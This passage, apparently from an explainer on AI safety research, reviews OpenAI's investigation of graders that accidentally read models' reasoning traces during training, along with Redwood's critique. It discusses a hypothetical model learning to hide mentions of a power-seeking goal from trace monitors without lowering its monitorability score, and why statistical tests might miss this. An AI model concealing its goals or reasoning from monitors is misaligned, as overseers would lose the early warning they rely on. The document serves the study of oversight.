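In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect whether graders had read traces, scanned its past training runs and found that they had while training several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that read traces had scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

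OpenAI offered two lines of evidence that this did little harm. First, it asked the same question of graders that could read the trace and graders that couldn't. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other about as often as two graders without the trace whose instructions were worded slightly differently. Second, monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

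Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect and removes about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have about deploying the models. But an effect could be too rare for either test to detect. Rewording a grader's instructions might by itself change 3% of verdicts, so the comparison couldn't rule out that reading the trace changed 1%.

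The reviewer imagines a policy that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those. They would make up 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the reviewer's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error). During training, the policy could learn not to mention the goal. Nothing else in its traces would need to change, so its monitorability score could stay the same.

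A general test could easily miss such a change. If one trace in a thousand originally mentioned the goal, a sample of 1,000 traces would have a 37% chance of containing no mention, so finding none after training would prove little. A 95% chance of seeing at least one mention would require about 3,000 traces.

Even fifteen affected attempts in a million could matter, because the training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If reading the trace changed 1% of verdicts on the affected attempts, 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

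The reviewer assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion, so if the trace accounts for a ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, training on N attempts should change the traces about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts where the trace determines the whole reward. But some training methods could amplify the pressure. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem, all with right answers, and the grader deducts 0.1 from one because of a remark in its trace. That attempt's advantage is −0.0875, and it would be closer to zero if the deduction were smaller. But if the method divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the method in *ScalePRM* did, the advantage becomes −2.65 whether the deduction is 0.1 or 0.001. If OpenAI uses such a method, the proportional estimate would understate the pressure wherever the attempts would otherwise earn equal rewards.

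OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, yet the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But other properties may change faster, and the reviewer would like to see the experiments repeated for rare remarks about misaligned goals.

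The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such remarks or other worrying ones. If it did, a monitor would probably still notice a model planning a harmful action. The bigger loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

Part of the reassurance depends on trusting OpenAI, whose staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough traces to know that it didn't happen. The reviewer finds the case reasonable if the missing information is favourable, but not convincing if OpenAI chose what to publish to reassure people. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because imitating earlier models and pressure on outputs may affect traces more. Astra's lower monitorability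 fits that warning, if OpenAI is right that direct grading didn't cause it.

### If the graders were people

The graders in these incidents were mostly language models or reward code, and nobody has published a similar investigation of human raters. Human judgement may still have had an indirect role in Anthropic's case through the preference models. If raters compared only finished answers, a preference model trained on their comparisons had no basis for scoring a rough draft, and it might give a trace a lower score for false starts that a person would have considered normal.

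These checks also could not detect whether a developer had shown traces to human raters. If raters see the trace while judging answers, their reactions to it can affect their ratings, and through them even a reward model that reads only answers. Korbak and colleagues describe this indirect route. A scan of that model's input would find no trace, and changing the trace would never change the reward. To detect the influence, the developer would need a record of what the raters saw when they gave each rating. The same applies to ratings from ordinary users if they see a summary of the reasoning beside the answer.

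When the raters are people, common features of traces may be a bigger concern than rare ones. If raters like confident reasoning, and confident traces usually come with confident answers, a reward model that sees only answers will learn to favour confident ones. But if a rater penalises one trace in a thousand for an alarming remark, and the answer looks like any other, that model will learn almost nothing from the penalty. A reward model that also sees traces could learn to penalise the remark, which would bring back the danger that Redwood describes.

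OpenAI's comparison of graders would be harder to repeat with human raters because their verdicts vary more. If two raters who saw only the answer disagreed 20% of the time, and showing one of them the trace raised this to 21%, a developer would need about 13,000 pairs of ratings in each condition to put the difference two standard errors from zero. With a few hundred pairs, a developer who found no difference could conclude little about whether training on the ratings was safe.

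A developer that wants people to reward sound derivations could ask the model to write one in its answer, as a student would in an exam. Raters could then mark every step without seeing the private trace. A separate group could read a sample of traces for signs of misbehaviour, and the developer would keep their verdicts out of the reward. The marking might still influence the trace, since the same model writes both, so the developer should test how monitorable the traces are before and after training on the marks.
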